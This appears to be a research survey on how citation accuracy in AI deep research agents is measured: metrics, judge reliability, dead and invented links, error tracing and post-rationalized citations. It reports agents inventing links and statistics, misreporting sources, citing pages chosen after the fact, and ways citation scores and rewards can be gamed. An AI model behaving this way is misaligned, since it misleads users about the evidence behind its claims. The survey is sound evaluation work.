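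Systems often rank differently on the two figures. In the 2025 results from Du and colleagues, Gemini Deep Research averaged 111 effective citations per report with an accuracy of 81%. Perplexity Deep Research had 31 effective citations, but its accuracy was 90%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had the highest accuracy, 94%, with fewer than ten effective citations. An agent can raise its accuracy by citing sources for only a few safe statements, or raise its count by writing a longer report, so either figure is easy to misread without the other.

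Neither figure weights statements by importance. A supported remark about a company's founding year counts as much as the conclusion the user asked for. Neither figure has an equivalent of the budget gate, so a report can break a basic requirement of the task without lowering its citation score.

A more recent comparison suggests that FACT can miss large differences between agents. Yu and colleagues tested two deep research frameworks on DeepResearch Bench and had GPT-5 examine records of the agents' work for errors. It found content that the retrieved sources only weakly supported in 25 of 100 tasks for Open Deep Research and 80 of 100 for Step Deep Research. Their FACT scores were much closer, at 0.468 and 0.414. One possible reason is that FACT's support check skips invented content that has no link. The error counts come from a language model too, and the two frameworks ran on different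 models, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

### Comparing every claim with every source

FACT tests a statement only against the page cited for it. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares each statement with every source the answer lists. It uses two matrices, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The citation matrix *C* has a 1 wherever the answer cites the source for the statement. The support matrix *S* has a 1 wherever the source supports the statement, whether or not the answer cites it there.

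Suppose an agent makes three claims about a wardrobe and lists three sources:

| Claim | Product page | Shipping page | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its price | Cited, supports | – | Cited, supports |
| Its height | Supports | Cited | – |
| Free delivery | – | Cited | – |

The matrices are:

$$
C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}
\qquad
S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}
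$$

An accurate citation is a cell with a 1 in both matrices. Two of the main ratios divide the number of accurate citations by different totals:

$$
\text{Citation accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{ij}C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}C_{ij}}=\frac{2}{4}
\qquad\qquad
\text{Citation thoroughness}=\frac{\sum_{ij}C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}S_{ij}}=\frac{2}{3}
$$

Two of the agent's four citations were accurate. It could have made three accurate citations with these sources, but it didn't cite the product page for the height.

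Three other ratios come from the matrices. The share of unsupported statements is 1/3, because no listed source supports free delivery. The share of uncited sources is 0/3, because the agent cited all three pages. (The published formula has the cited sources in the numerator, but the worked example beside it counts the uncited ones.) Source necessity is the smallest share of the listed sources that supports every statement the full list supports. Here the product page alone supports both the price and the height, so the result is 1/3.

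The method Narayanan Venkit and colleagues describe for identifying necessary sources doesn't quite match that definition. They look for a minimum vertex cover, the smallest set of claims and sources that touches every support link. In the example, the product page and the blog together form such a set, so the method could count the blog as necessary even though it adds nothing.

The height and delivery claims show why two matrices are useful. FACT would fail both claims, since neither is supported by its cited page. The support matrix shows that the agent had a good source for the height but attached the wrong link, and that it had no source for free delivery. A user would probably want to treat these errors differently. But neither matrix would change if the price on the product page were outdated.

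The remaining three measures concern the text. One is the share of statements that are relevant to the question. The other two apply only to debate questions and record whether an answer presents just one side and whether it does so with great confidence.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine search and deep research services, with results as of August 2025. GPT-5 was the judge. The deep research services did as follows:

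| Service | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |

YouChat had the second-best citation accuracy, yet about three quarters of its relevant statements weren't supported by any source it listed. It listed 57 sources per answer on average and left two thirds of them uncited. Judging YouChat only by its accuracy, or only by the length of its source list, would make it look far better than it was. All five services also gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions. A support check can't detect this, because every statement in a one-sided answer may have a good source.

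The exact percentages deserve some caution. On 100 checks of factual support, the judge's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels. The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in the text but 50.3% in the table. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. Its averages imply that three or four of about six citations per answer were accurate, but almost none of its relevant statements had any support. Both could be true if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements the judge considered irrelevant, which would be odd.

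Citation accuracy also varies widely between benchmarks. Perplexity Deep Research scored 90% on the benchmark by Du and colleagues and 58% on the one by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, and Gemini Deep Research scored 81% and 50%. The benchmarks used different questions and judges and were run on different dates, so the gap can't be attributed to the formulas. Still, a citation accuracy of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark produced it.

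Scoring methods differ in how they treat unreadable pages. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not retrieve about 15% of the URLs, because of paywalls or missing pages, and left those sources out of the ratios that need page text. *Mind2Web 2* fails a claim if its only cited page is inaccessible. An agent that cites many dead links would therefore lose much more under *Mind2Web 2*'s tree.

### Scores as training rewards

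Developers also use these scores to train agents. Xie and colleagues trained the QUEST models partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines a rubric score *r* and a citation score *f*:

$$
R = 0.75\,r + 0.25\,f\,r
$$

For tasks with checkable answers, *r* comes from a rubric tree. The citation score *f* is the share of supported citations among those the judge could classify as supported or unsupported. It is 0 if the answer has no citations. An answer with *r* = 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6 if all its classified citations are supported and 0.45 if none are. Because the formula multiplies *f* by *r*, an answer that fails the task completely gets no reward for good citations.

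The citation score leaves out citations that the judge labels "unknown", so an answer with two supported citations and eight unknown ones would get a perfect score. The citation term also rewards a supported claim equally whether the cited page is right or wrong, so it gives an agent no incentive to look for a more reliable page.

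## How accurate the checks are and what they have found

A judge can make an agent seem less accurate than it is by rejecting good citations, or more accurate by accepting bad ones. Researchers usually test a judge by having people make the same decisions and comparing the results. The judges in *Mind2Web 2* did very well on such a test in 2025. Studies from 2026 found that other judges often disagree about which citations are bad, so published failure rates are hard to compare.

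### The audit of Mind2Web 2

For the audit, the researchers drew 15 tasks at random and took two answers to each, from two different agents. They excluded answers that had been used to refine the evaluation scripts and answers that had failed completely. The single auditor knew the tasks from an earlier study of the agents' errors but had never worked on the judges.

The auditor approved all 15 rubric trees, with small suggestions about partial credit in two, and then did 720 of the Verifier's leaf checks by hand. The software normally skips the remaining checks once a critical one fails, but the researchers turned this off so that every leaf got a verdict.

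The auditor and the software disagreed on 35 checks. An experienced developer of the judges went through these with the auditor and attributed them as follows:

| Cause of the disagreement | Checks |
|---|---|
| Mistake by the auditor | 27 |
| Verifier too strict or too lenient | 3 |
| Supporting text hidden in a collapsed part of the page | 4 |
| Two cited sources with different years | 1 |

The researchers count the three Verifier mistakes and the four hidden passages as errors, which gives 713 correct verdicts out of 720, or 99.03%.

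The judges are probably accurate. They matched the auditor on 95% of the checks even before anyone reviewed the disagreements. But the rise from 95% to 99% depends on the opinion of someone who had helped build the judges. The review also covered only the disagreements, so it would have missed any case where the auditor and the Verifier made the same mistake. That could easily have happened a few times, since the auditor made at least 27 mistakes. A second auditor and an outside referee would have made the result more convincing.

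An error rate of 1% can still affect the final scores. If the Verifier had a 1% chance of misjudging each leaf, independently of the others, about 29% of answers with 34 leaves would contain at least one wrong verdict. Some of these errors wouldn't change the score, but Success Rate requires every part of an answer to pass, so one wrong rejection can turn a success into a failure.

*Mind2Web 2* compares its 99% figure with those of automatic evaluators for simpler web tasks, which it reports as below 90%. That comparison is now out of date, because *WebRetriever* (2026) reports that its own evaluator agreed with people on 97% of attempts at such tasks, compared with 85 to 87% for an older evaluator, WebJudge. The comparison also favored *Mind2Web 2* because those evaluators judge a whole attempt at a task, which is harder than checking one claim against one page.

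Other tests of support checks give somewhat lower figures. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested three judges on 101 claims, roughly half of them supported. This balance matters because a judge that accepts every citation will be right 90% of the time if 90% of the citations are good. The judges agreed with a human annotator 90 to 95% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash caught all 46 claims that the annotator considered unsupported, and GPT-5.2 missed one. Two people who labelled the same 49 claims agreed on only 88% of them, so some of the judges' disagreement with the annotator probably comes from claims that are hard for anyone to judge.

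Agreement among several language models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests whether references exist rather than whether pages support claims, had three models vote on 132 references. The majority was right on 97.5% of the 80 invented references but only 33% of the 52 real ones. The real references were hard cases because earlier labels had wrongly marked them as invented, so 33% isn't a typical accuracy. Still, the three models often made the same mistake, which voting can't correct.

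### How the choice of judge changes the result

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) compared five judges on the same cited answers, which four open models wrote in response to questions about scientific literature. The most lenient judge found about 3% of the citations unsupported, and the strictest found between 14 and 18%.

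To see why, Goo and colleagues also ran the judges on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had already labelled:

| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check attribution, accepts almost half of the bad citations. DeBERTa-NLI, a model that tests whether one text implies another, catches nearly all of them but also rejects three quarters of the good ones. Many of the extra failures flagged by strict judges are therefore false alarms. These percentages don't carry over directly to the agents' answers, though. If DeBERTa-NLI had rejected three quarters of the good citations there too, it would have flagged far more than 18%.

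The judges also disagree about which citations to flag. When Goo and colleagues compared three judges on 300 cited sentences, agreement was 0.90 to 0.96 on accepted citations but only 0.27 to 0.30 on flagged ones.

Suppose two judges each flag 10 citations out of 100, and only 3 citations are on both lists. They both accept 83 citations, so their agreement on accepted citations is (2 × 83) / (90 + 90) = 0.92. Their agreement on flagged citations is (2 × 3) / (10 + 10) = 0.30. Both judges would give an unsupported rate of 10%, but a person who reviewed only the first judge's list would miss 7 of the 10 citations on the second's.

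The PricewaterhouseCoopers group that developed the parser and three checks in "Cited but Not Verified" studied the same problem that month in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). They built a long report on 25 topics and deliberately corrupted about 60% of its claims, for example by changing dates, reversing causes or linking to the wrong page. Six language models proposed labels for the resulting 624 pairs of claims and citations. A person reviewed all the labels and settled disagreements between the models.

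They then tested eight judges, two of which had also helped propose the labels. The judges rejected at least 86% of even the most subtly altered claims. Their main weakness was wrongly rejecting good citations. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the supported ones, and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the differences in their overall accuracy on factual support could be due to chance.

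The effect on a benchmark is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the true share of supported citations, *r* the share of supported citations that the judge rejects, and *a* the share of unsupported citations that it accepts. The measured share *m* is:

$$
m = p(1-r) + (1-p)a
$$

If 90% of an agent's citations are good, and the judge rejects 30% of good citations and accepts 5% of bad ones, then *m* = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.635. The agent appears to have 36.5% bad citations, more than three times the true 10%. Rankings can still be correct if the judge is equally strict with every agent, but the percentages can't be read as the true shares of good citations.

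Leung and colleagues used a single artificial report in which only 18% of the citations were good, so their judges' error rates may differ on ordinary answers. Their results are still a good reason to publish a judge's two error rates along with its scores.

### A flagging rule with a target catch rate

Instead of looking for a perfect judge, Goo and colleagues set a threshold that should catch a chosen share of unsupported citations. Their judge, AttrScore-3B, gives each citation a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of support. They use split conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution:

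1. People label a sample of citations, and the evaluator keeps the *n* unsupported ones.
2. The judge scores these, and the evaluator sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
3. The evaluator chooses *α*, the share of unsupported citations that the rule may miss.
4. The threshold *τ* is the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
5. The system flags every new citation with a score of *τ* or lower.

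Suppose there are 25 labelled unsupported citations and the evaluator wants to catch 90%. Then *k* is 26 × 0.9 = 23.4, rounded up to 24. If a new unsupported citation is similar to the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 26 positions, which are below the lowest labelled score, between any two neighbouring scores, or above the highest. The rule flags it in 24 of these positions, so the chance of catching it is 24/26, or about 92%. A simpler threshold, set without the correction for sample size, caught only 85% in the researchers' test.

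Before flagging a citation, the system looks for a better source among the passages the agent already has. If the judge confirms that another passage supports the claim, the system changes only the link. In real answers this rarely worked, because most claims that deserved flagging had no support in any of the passages.

The guarantee fails if the new citations are harder to judge than the labelled ones. The researchers set thresholds using passages that were easy to recognise as unsupportive, with an average score of 0.20. They then tested these thresholds on unsupported claims from another dataset, where the passages were closer to the subject and scored 0.50 on average. The threshold meant to catch 90% of unsupported claims caught 37%, and the one meant to catch 98% caught 61%. Evaluators can restore the guarantee by labelling harder examples and setting a new threshold, but the system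 will then flag more good citations for people to review. At the original 90% setting, it flagged 3.3% of citations from the literature agent OpenScholar and 6.1% of those from PaperQA2, another literature agent.

### Errors in the answers

The researchers behind *Mind2Web 2* also had people look for errors directly, without relying on the automatic judges. They took 30 tasks and one answer per task from each of five agents, collected between April and June 2025. The annotators used seven categories:

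| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Information not found | Perplexity Pro Search replied that it couldn't find the requested information |
| Part of the answer missing | ChatGPT Search covered Nobel Prize winners for 2004–2014 instead of 2004–2024 |
| Broken requirement | OpenAI's Operator proposed a $1,277.97 shopping list for a budget of $200–$600 |
| Invalid link | Operator invented three addresses that resembled Federal Reserve and Reuters pages |
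| Missing link | Operator gave the birthplaces of Nobel Prize winners without any sources |
| Irrelevant page | ChatGPT Search cited a page that had nothing to do with its claims about characters' abilities |
| Misreported page | Perplexity Pro Search gave inaccurate details from a useful page |

The researchers define an agent's hallucination rate as the share of tasks with an invalid link, an irrelevant page or a misreported page. OpenAI Deep Research had the lowest rate, 23%, or about 7 of the 30 tasks. The other four agents had rates of at least 50%.

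A task counts as a hallucination if it contains even one faulty citation, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of an agent's claims were wrong. The term "hallucination" is also loose, because the invalid links included expired pages as well as invented ones. The researchers still consider their rates underestimates, because hallucination may also contribute to errors in the other categories.

Agents that found the right page didn't always cite it correctly. In a task about fellowships, Operator opened the right page but gave a URL that differed from the real one by a few words. A support check would treat this citation the same as one to a page the agent had never visited.

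The human participants' mistakes were different from the agents'. They completed all parts of the tasks and invented no links, but they often overlooked requirements. One participant listed the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada, as an American university. OpenAI Deep Research broke requirements less often than the human participants did.

### Dead and invented links

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) measured link failures on a much larger scale, testing about 23,000 links from ten systems' answers to DeepResearch Bench. When a link failed, the researchers searched for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they classified the page as having disappeared. If it didn't, they classified the link as invented.

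Depending on the system, 5 to 18% of the links were dead, and 3 to 13% appeared to be invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rates, with 18.5% dead links, including 13.3% that appeared to be invented. It also cited the most, at 113 links per question. OpenAI Deep Research had 10.1% dead links, but only 3.5% appeared to be invented. Most of its dead links had once led to real pages, so an outdated search index could explain many of them.

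Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented links a lower bound, but this is doubtful because their method counts real pages as invented if they have disappeared and the archive never saved them. The method does avoid another source of error, since it doesn't count a page as dead just because it blocks automated visitors.

They also tested newer models on questions from experts in 32 fields. The share of dead links was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In healthcare and medicine, Claude's rate was 17.4%.

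These failures are relatively easy to fix. When the researchers gave the same three models a tool for checking links while they worked, confirmed dead links fell below 1%. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 16.0% to 0.6% on that set of questions. The tool couldn't classify another 10 to 20% of links, mostly because of blocked pages, paywalls and slow responses. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, still had a dead-link rate of 7.5% because it kept suggesting addresses the tool had already rejected.

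Later models seem to invent fewer links in ordinary use. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (September 2026), Amani, Lee and colleagues studied conversations that 613 people had donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and sent 1,000 prompts directly to models including GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3. Using the categories from the April study, they classified only 1 to 2% of cited links as invented. The models were newer, but their answers were also shorter, averaging one to eight citations, so the improvement may not extend to long research reports.

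### Working links that don't support the claim

Onweller and colleagues published the results of their three checks in May 2026. They had 14 language models write research reports, and most of the links worked and led to relevant pages. The third check, whether the page supported the claim, went much worse. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
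|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Across the frontier models, at least 94% of links worked, at least 80% of pages were relevant, and 39 to 77% of citations passed the third check. Newer models didn't always score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2.

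Onweller and colleagues call the last column "factual accuracy", but it measures agreement with the cited page. A score of 77% therefore doesn't mean that 77% of the claims were true or that the other 23% were false.

The scores may also be too low because the judge wrongly rejects some citations. The eight judges that Leung and colleagues tested in the same evaluation pipeline rejected between 18 and 47% of supported citations. If a judge made errors at those rates on ordinary reports, a report with perfect citations would score only 53 to 82%. Many false rejections could then have lowered even the best score in the table.

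The results also depend on how much text the judge receives. Onweller and colleagues give a limit of 5,000 characters for the relevance check but none for the support check. If the same limit applied to both, the judge would reject claims whose evidence came later on the page. Goo and colleagues warn that keeping only the beginning of a passage can make the measured rate of unsupported citations several times higher.

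In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, the steps in which an agent searches or opens a page. The table shows the share of citations that passed the support check:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
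| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4 fell by 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 22, an average drop of 42 points. Both models still cited working, relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mixed up facts as they collected more material.

That is plausible, but the parser could also have contributed, because it can apply one link to several sentences before it. If longer searches led to reports with more sentences per link, more sentences would fail the check even if the model had cited the last one correctly.

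The size of the fall is also uncertain. The researchers give no sample sizes or confidence intervals for this experiment. They describe 130 questions in the main experiment, but the models' reported success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are possible with 30 questions and not with 130. Both models declined steadily, so some real effect is likely, but two models aren't enough to establish a general rule about longer searches.

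The September study by Amani and colleagues found that the citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30 to 46% of cases. Other claims had support elsewhere in the answer's cited pages, or in pages that the agent had retrieved but not cited. At least 15 to 20% had no support in any of these pages. In a sample, the automatic verdicts matched human ones 93% of the time. But the researchers used a different judge for each company's models, so differences between companies could come partly from the judges.

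### Where citation errors begin

A deep research system often consists of several agents. Searchers collect and shorten web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A citation can go wrong at any of these stages.

In August 2026, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced such errors in three open systems (*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, 2026). They had a judge, GPT-5 mini, compare a faulty sentence in the final report with the material given to the agent that wrote it. If that agent had handled its material correctly, they repeated the test on the agent that had supplied the relevant text.

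The method distinguishes four errors. An agent can write something its material doesn't support, rely on material that had no citation, leave out the citations altogether, or keep only some of the citations it needs. The first is a hallucination, while the other three are failures to document information the agent had received.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. Yet when Hirsch and colleagues sampled each agent's work separately, the orchestrator made mistakes in only 31% of its sentences, compared with 71% for the researcher. Many of the researcher's mistakes evidently never reached the final report. The tracing method also tends to raise the orchestrator's share of errors, because it works backwards and stops at the first faulty agent it finds.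 If both agents mishandled a sentence, the error is attributed to the orchestrator.

Search agents seem to make far more errors when they combine several pages than when they work from one. AI-Q's searcher made mistakes in 4% of the snippets it copied from single pages but in 62% of its summaries of several pages. In another system, MS-Agent, summaries of single pages had an error rate below 1%.

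The third system, TrajectoryKit, used a smaller language model throughout. Its cited sources supported only 7.1% of the claims that needed a citation, compared with 58.7% for AI-Q and 28.5% for MS-Agent. Its errors were mostly hallucinations, and it often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Hirsch and colleagues think the weaker model is the main reason, but they didn't test TrajectoryKit with a stronger one.

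In a test on 50 questions, two simple changes to AI-Q each raised the share of supported claims from about 65% to 70%, without a noticeable loss in report quality. One replaced the researcher's notes with snippets from the original pages, and the other added an instruction for the orchestrator not to use uncited information. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so the exact gain is uncertain.

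The judge also adds uncertainty. On 50 sentences, it chose the same label as the human annotators 76% of the time. It chose from six labels, including "no citation needed" and "no issues", which is harder than a yes-or-no support check. The figures therefore show which parts of a system need attention more reliably than they show the exact share of errors each part causes.

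## What the truthful-source assumption says and what it lets through

The risk of the truthful-source assumption depends largely on the kind of fact. A news article can easily be wrong about a death toll, while a shop's own page rarely gets its listed price wrong.

### The assumption and two related rules

*Mind2Web 2* states the assumption in an appendix on its limitations. Its evaluation relies on links, "presupposing that cited URLs provide truthful and credible information". The researchers acknowledge that the web contains misinformation but consider judging individual sources outside the scope of their work.

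The assumption mentions credibility, but the score only requires the statements the agent took from a page to be true. The rest of the page can be full of mistakes.

In another appendix, the researchers warn that search agents could spread misinformation, and they call reliable evaluation the first line of defence. Their evaluation can catch falsehoods that an agent invents, but because they assume that cited pages are true, it will usually miss those that an agent copies from a page.

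Two of the benchmark's other rules about cited pages are easy to confuse with the truthful-source assumption. The first, the single-page rule, requires that one page be enough to settle each check. Suppose an agent writes that a museum is older than a library and cites one page for each founding date. Neither page supports the comparison alone, so a script has to check the two dates separately and then compare them. The rule can lead a judge to reject a true claim, but it doesn't address whether the pages are right.

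The one-source rule lets a claim pass if any of its cited pages supports it. An evaluator could drop this rule and still assume that pages are true whenever they agree. For example, the evaluator could fail every claim on which the cited pages disagree and pass those on which they agree.

### The claim with two years

The audit of the benchmark's judges included one such conflict, in which the answer was 2016 but one cited page gave 2016 and another gave 2017. The auditor relied on the 2017 page and marked the answer wrong, but the researchers kept the software's verdict that it was correct under the one-source rule. They treat 2017 as the incorrect year without explaining how they knew.

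At least one of the two pages was wrong, unless they were about different events. So the truthful-source assumption probably failed for a cited page in the benchmark's own audit.

More than one of the 720 checks may have involved a false page. The auditor repeated the Verifier's checks, so if an agent had cited only one page and that page had the wrong year, both would have accepted the claim. This conflict was noticed because the agent cited a second page and the auditor happened to rely on it. The audit's 99% accuracy is for judging whether cited pages support claims, and it would have been just as high if many of those pages had been wrong.

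The one-source rule also means that an extra citation can help a claim pass but never make it fail. Suppose a false claim appears on 5% of the pages an agent might cite. With one citation, the claim has a 5% chance of passing. With five citations to independent pages, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Failing every claim with conflicting citations would remove this advantage, but it would also penalize some correct answers. If 2016 was the right year, the agent would have lost credit because it also cited a page that disagreed. It could have avoided the penalty by leaving that page out, but that would have made the answer less informative.

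### Facts that a page settles and facts that it reports

A page settles a claim if the page itself, or the organisation behind it, makes the claim true. "The shop lists the desk at $220" is true because the product page shows $220. "The desk costs $220" is a slightly stronger claim, since the price at checkout could differ, but the page nearly settles it. Similarly, GitHub generates the page for a commit (a recorded change to software) from the repository's own records, so it is hard to imagine better evidence of the commit's identifying number.

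A page can be wrong when it reports a fact that doesn't depend on the page itself, such as a death toll. Early counts after an earthquake are often incomplete, so the official figure an article correctly gave on Monday may be far too low by Friday. The accuracy of a page about a drug's effect depends on the quality of the trials and on how well the writer understood them. Several pages that agree may all be repeating the same mistaken report.

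A single task can contain both kinds of claim. One task in *Mind2Web 2* asks for the latest winner of the Pritzker Prize, an architecture award, along with the winner's highest degree and two completed projects. A human participant cited the prize's website for the winner, Liu Jiakun, and Wikipedia for his degree. The prize's organisers choose the winner, so their website is close to conclusive, but Wikipedia's editors report the degree second-hand and could be wrong.

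| Claim | Cited page | What the page can show |
|---|---|---|
| A desk's listed price | The shop's product page | Nearly settles it |
| A commit's number | The commit's page on GitHub | Nearly settles it |
| The winner of a prize | The prize's website | Nearly settles it |
| The winner's highest degree | Wikipedia | Reports it |
| A death toll | A news article | Reports it |
| A drug's effect | A health website | Reports it |

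Whether a page can establish a claim depends on who published the page as well as on the type of claim. A shop's own page is nearly enough to establish the shop's price, but a travel blog that mentions the same price only reports it.

Small differences in a task's wording also affect whether a cited page can prove the answer. In the benchmark's software library task, the agent must find the real name "displayed on their GitHub profile page" for each contributor. The profile page proves which name is displayed, but not that it is the person's real name, because users can type in whatever they like. The agent must also find the first commit that added support for the LLaVA model. A commit's page can't prove that no earlier one exists, which is a good reason for the script to compare the commit with an answer key. Under the benchmark's instructions, task writers should likewise avoid words such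 as "cheapest" unless the evaluator can verify them.

An agent can make a claim less likely to be false by attributing it to a source. "The ministry put the death toll at 40" is true if the ministry gave that figure, even if the figure was wrong, but "Forty people died" is true only if the figure was right. If the cited page quotes the ministry, an evaluation that assumes the page is true will usually accept both sentences, so the agent gains nothing from writing the more careful one.

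The truthful-source assumption is therefore reasonable for many shopping and software tasks, as long as the agent cites the shop or the repository itself. It is much riskier for questions about medicine, history or current events, where most pages report facts that their publishers don't control.

### How support and truth can diverge

The effect on a score is easy to work out. Let *s* be the share of an agent's claims that their cited pages support. Let *t* be the share of those supported claims that are true, and *u* the share of the unsupported claims that are true. Then:

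$$
\text{Share of all claims that are true} = st + (1-s)u
$$

An error-free support check measures *s*. The truthful-source assumption sets *t* to 1, so the evaluator reads *s* as the share of claims that are both supported and true, but the actual share is *st*.

This can reverse a ranking, as two imaginary agents show. The numbers here and in the rest of the calculation are illustrative, not measurements.

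| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims supported (*s*) | 90% | 80% |
| Supported claims that are true (*t*) | 80% | 95% |
| Claims both supported and true (*st*) | 72% | 76% |

A support check puts Agent A ten points ahead, although Agent B gives the user more claims that are both supported and true. With the other numbers unchanged, Agent B gives more such claims whenever over 90% of its supported claims are true. If *u* is the same for both agents, counting all true claims widens Agent B's lead, because it makes more unsupported claims and some of them may be true.

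The support score can also be too low. Its difference from the overall share of true claims is:

$$
s - \bigl[st + (1-s)u\bigr] = s(1-t) - (1-s)u
$$

False claims that get credit make up *s*(1 − *t*) of all claims, and true claims that get none make up (1 − *s*)*u*. If 90% of supported claims and 60% of unsupported claims are true, an agent that supports 60% of its claims scores 60%, although 78% of its claims are true. An agent that supports 98% scores 98%, although only about 89% are true. So the assumption probably matters more as agents get better at citing. The score mainly reflects missing support when many citations are bad, but when nearly all of them are good, the main remaining errors come from false pages, which the score doesn't count.

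Small risks also add up in long answers. If an answer contains 20 independent sourced claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Nearly one in five such answers would pass every support check yet contain at least one false claim. Real claims aren't fully independent, though. If all 20 came from one page that was either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance that all are true would stay at 99%. An answer that draws on many sites is closer to the independent case.

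A support score can also stay the same when an agent's sources improve. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested a language model small enough to run on a laptop. The model wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions, each taken from the title and abstract of a real paper. It received the papers that the real paper cited in one version of the test, and whatever a search tool found in a fixed collection in the other. When the model saw 1,500 characters of each source, a judge found 58% of its cited claims supported in both versions.

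With only 400 characters per source, the support score was higher for the search results (45%) than for the authors' references (37%). Chaganti also multiplied each support score by the share of the authors' references that the brief cited. The authors' references then scored higher, at 0.23 compared with 0.18 for the search results.

The original authors' choices indicate relevance more than truth, so this doesn't directly test the truthful-source assumption. A second judge also found the two versions only roughly equal at 1,500 characters. Still, the support scores alone would have shown little or no benefit from giving the model much better sources.

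### Whether the agent used the page

A page can support a claim that the agent didn't learn from it, as when a system adds citations after writing. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a language model retrieved documents to answer from.) A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the model to write that statement.

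If a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany from memory and then cites a document that happens to agree, the citation is correct but not faithful. This is called post-rationalization.

Wallat and colleagues looked for this behaviour in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They then took a few words from each answer, added them to a passage that the model hadn't cited for those words, and ran the model again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document, and in 57% when the passage was relevant but had gone uncited the first time.

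*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

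They also ran a control without the planted words, to see how often the model would have cited the same passages anyway. In the control, the model never cited relevant passages that it hadn't cited originally. With the planted words, it cited them for 9 to 15% of sentences on three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, and for 3% on a set with other web text. These rates are much lower than 57%, but the two studies used different models. Wallat and colleagues also counted only cases where the planted words reappeared in the new answer, while Khan and Bhuyan did not require this.

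These results may not show post-rationalization. Once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and haven't checked the cases by hand. Neither study let the model search the web, so the rates may not apply to search agents. The tests do show that a few matching words can change which passage a model cites.

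How much a supported claim should reassure a reader depends partly on how the agent arrived at it. A claim the agent learned from the cited page is only as reliable as that page. If the agent remembered the claim and then looked for a page to cite, the page isn't independent confirmation, because the agent chose it for agreeing with the claim. The web is so large that the agent can often find a page that agrees with a false memory too, and the support check gives the same verdict in all these cases.

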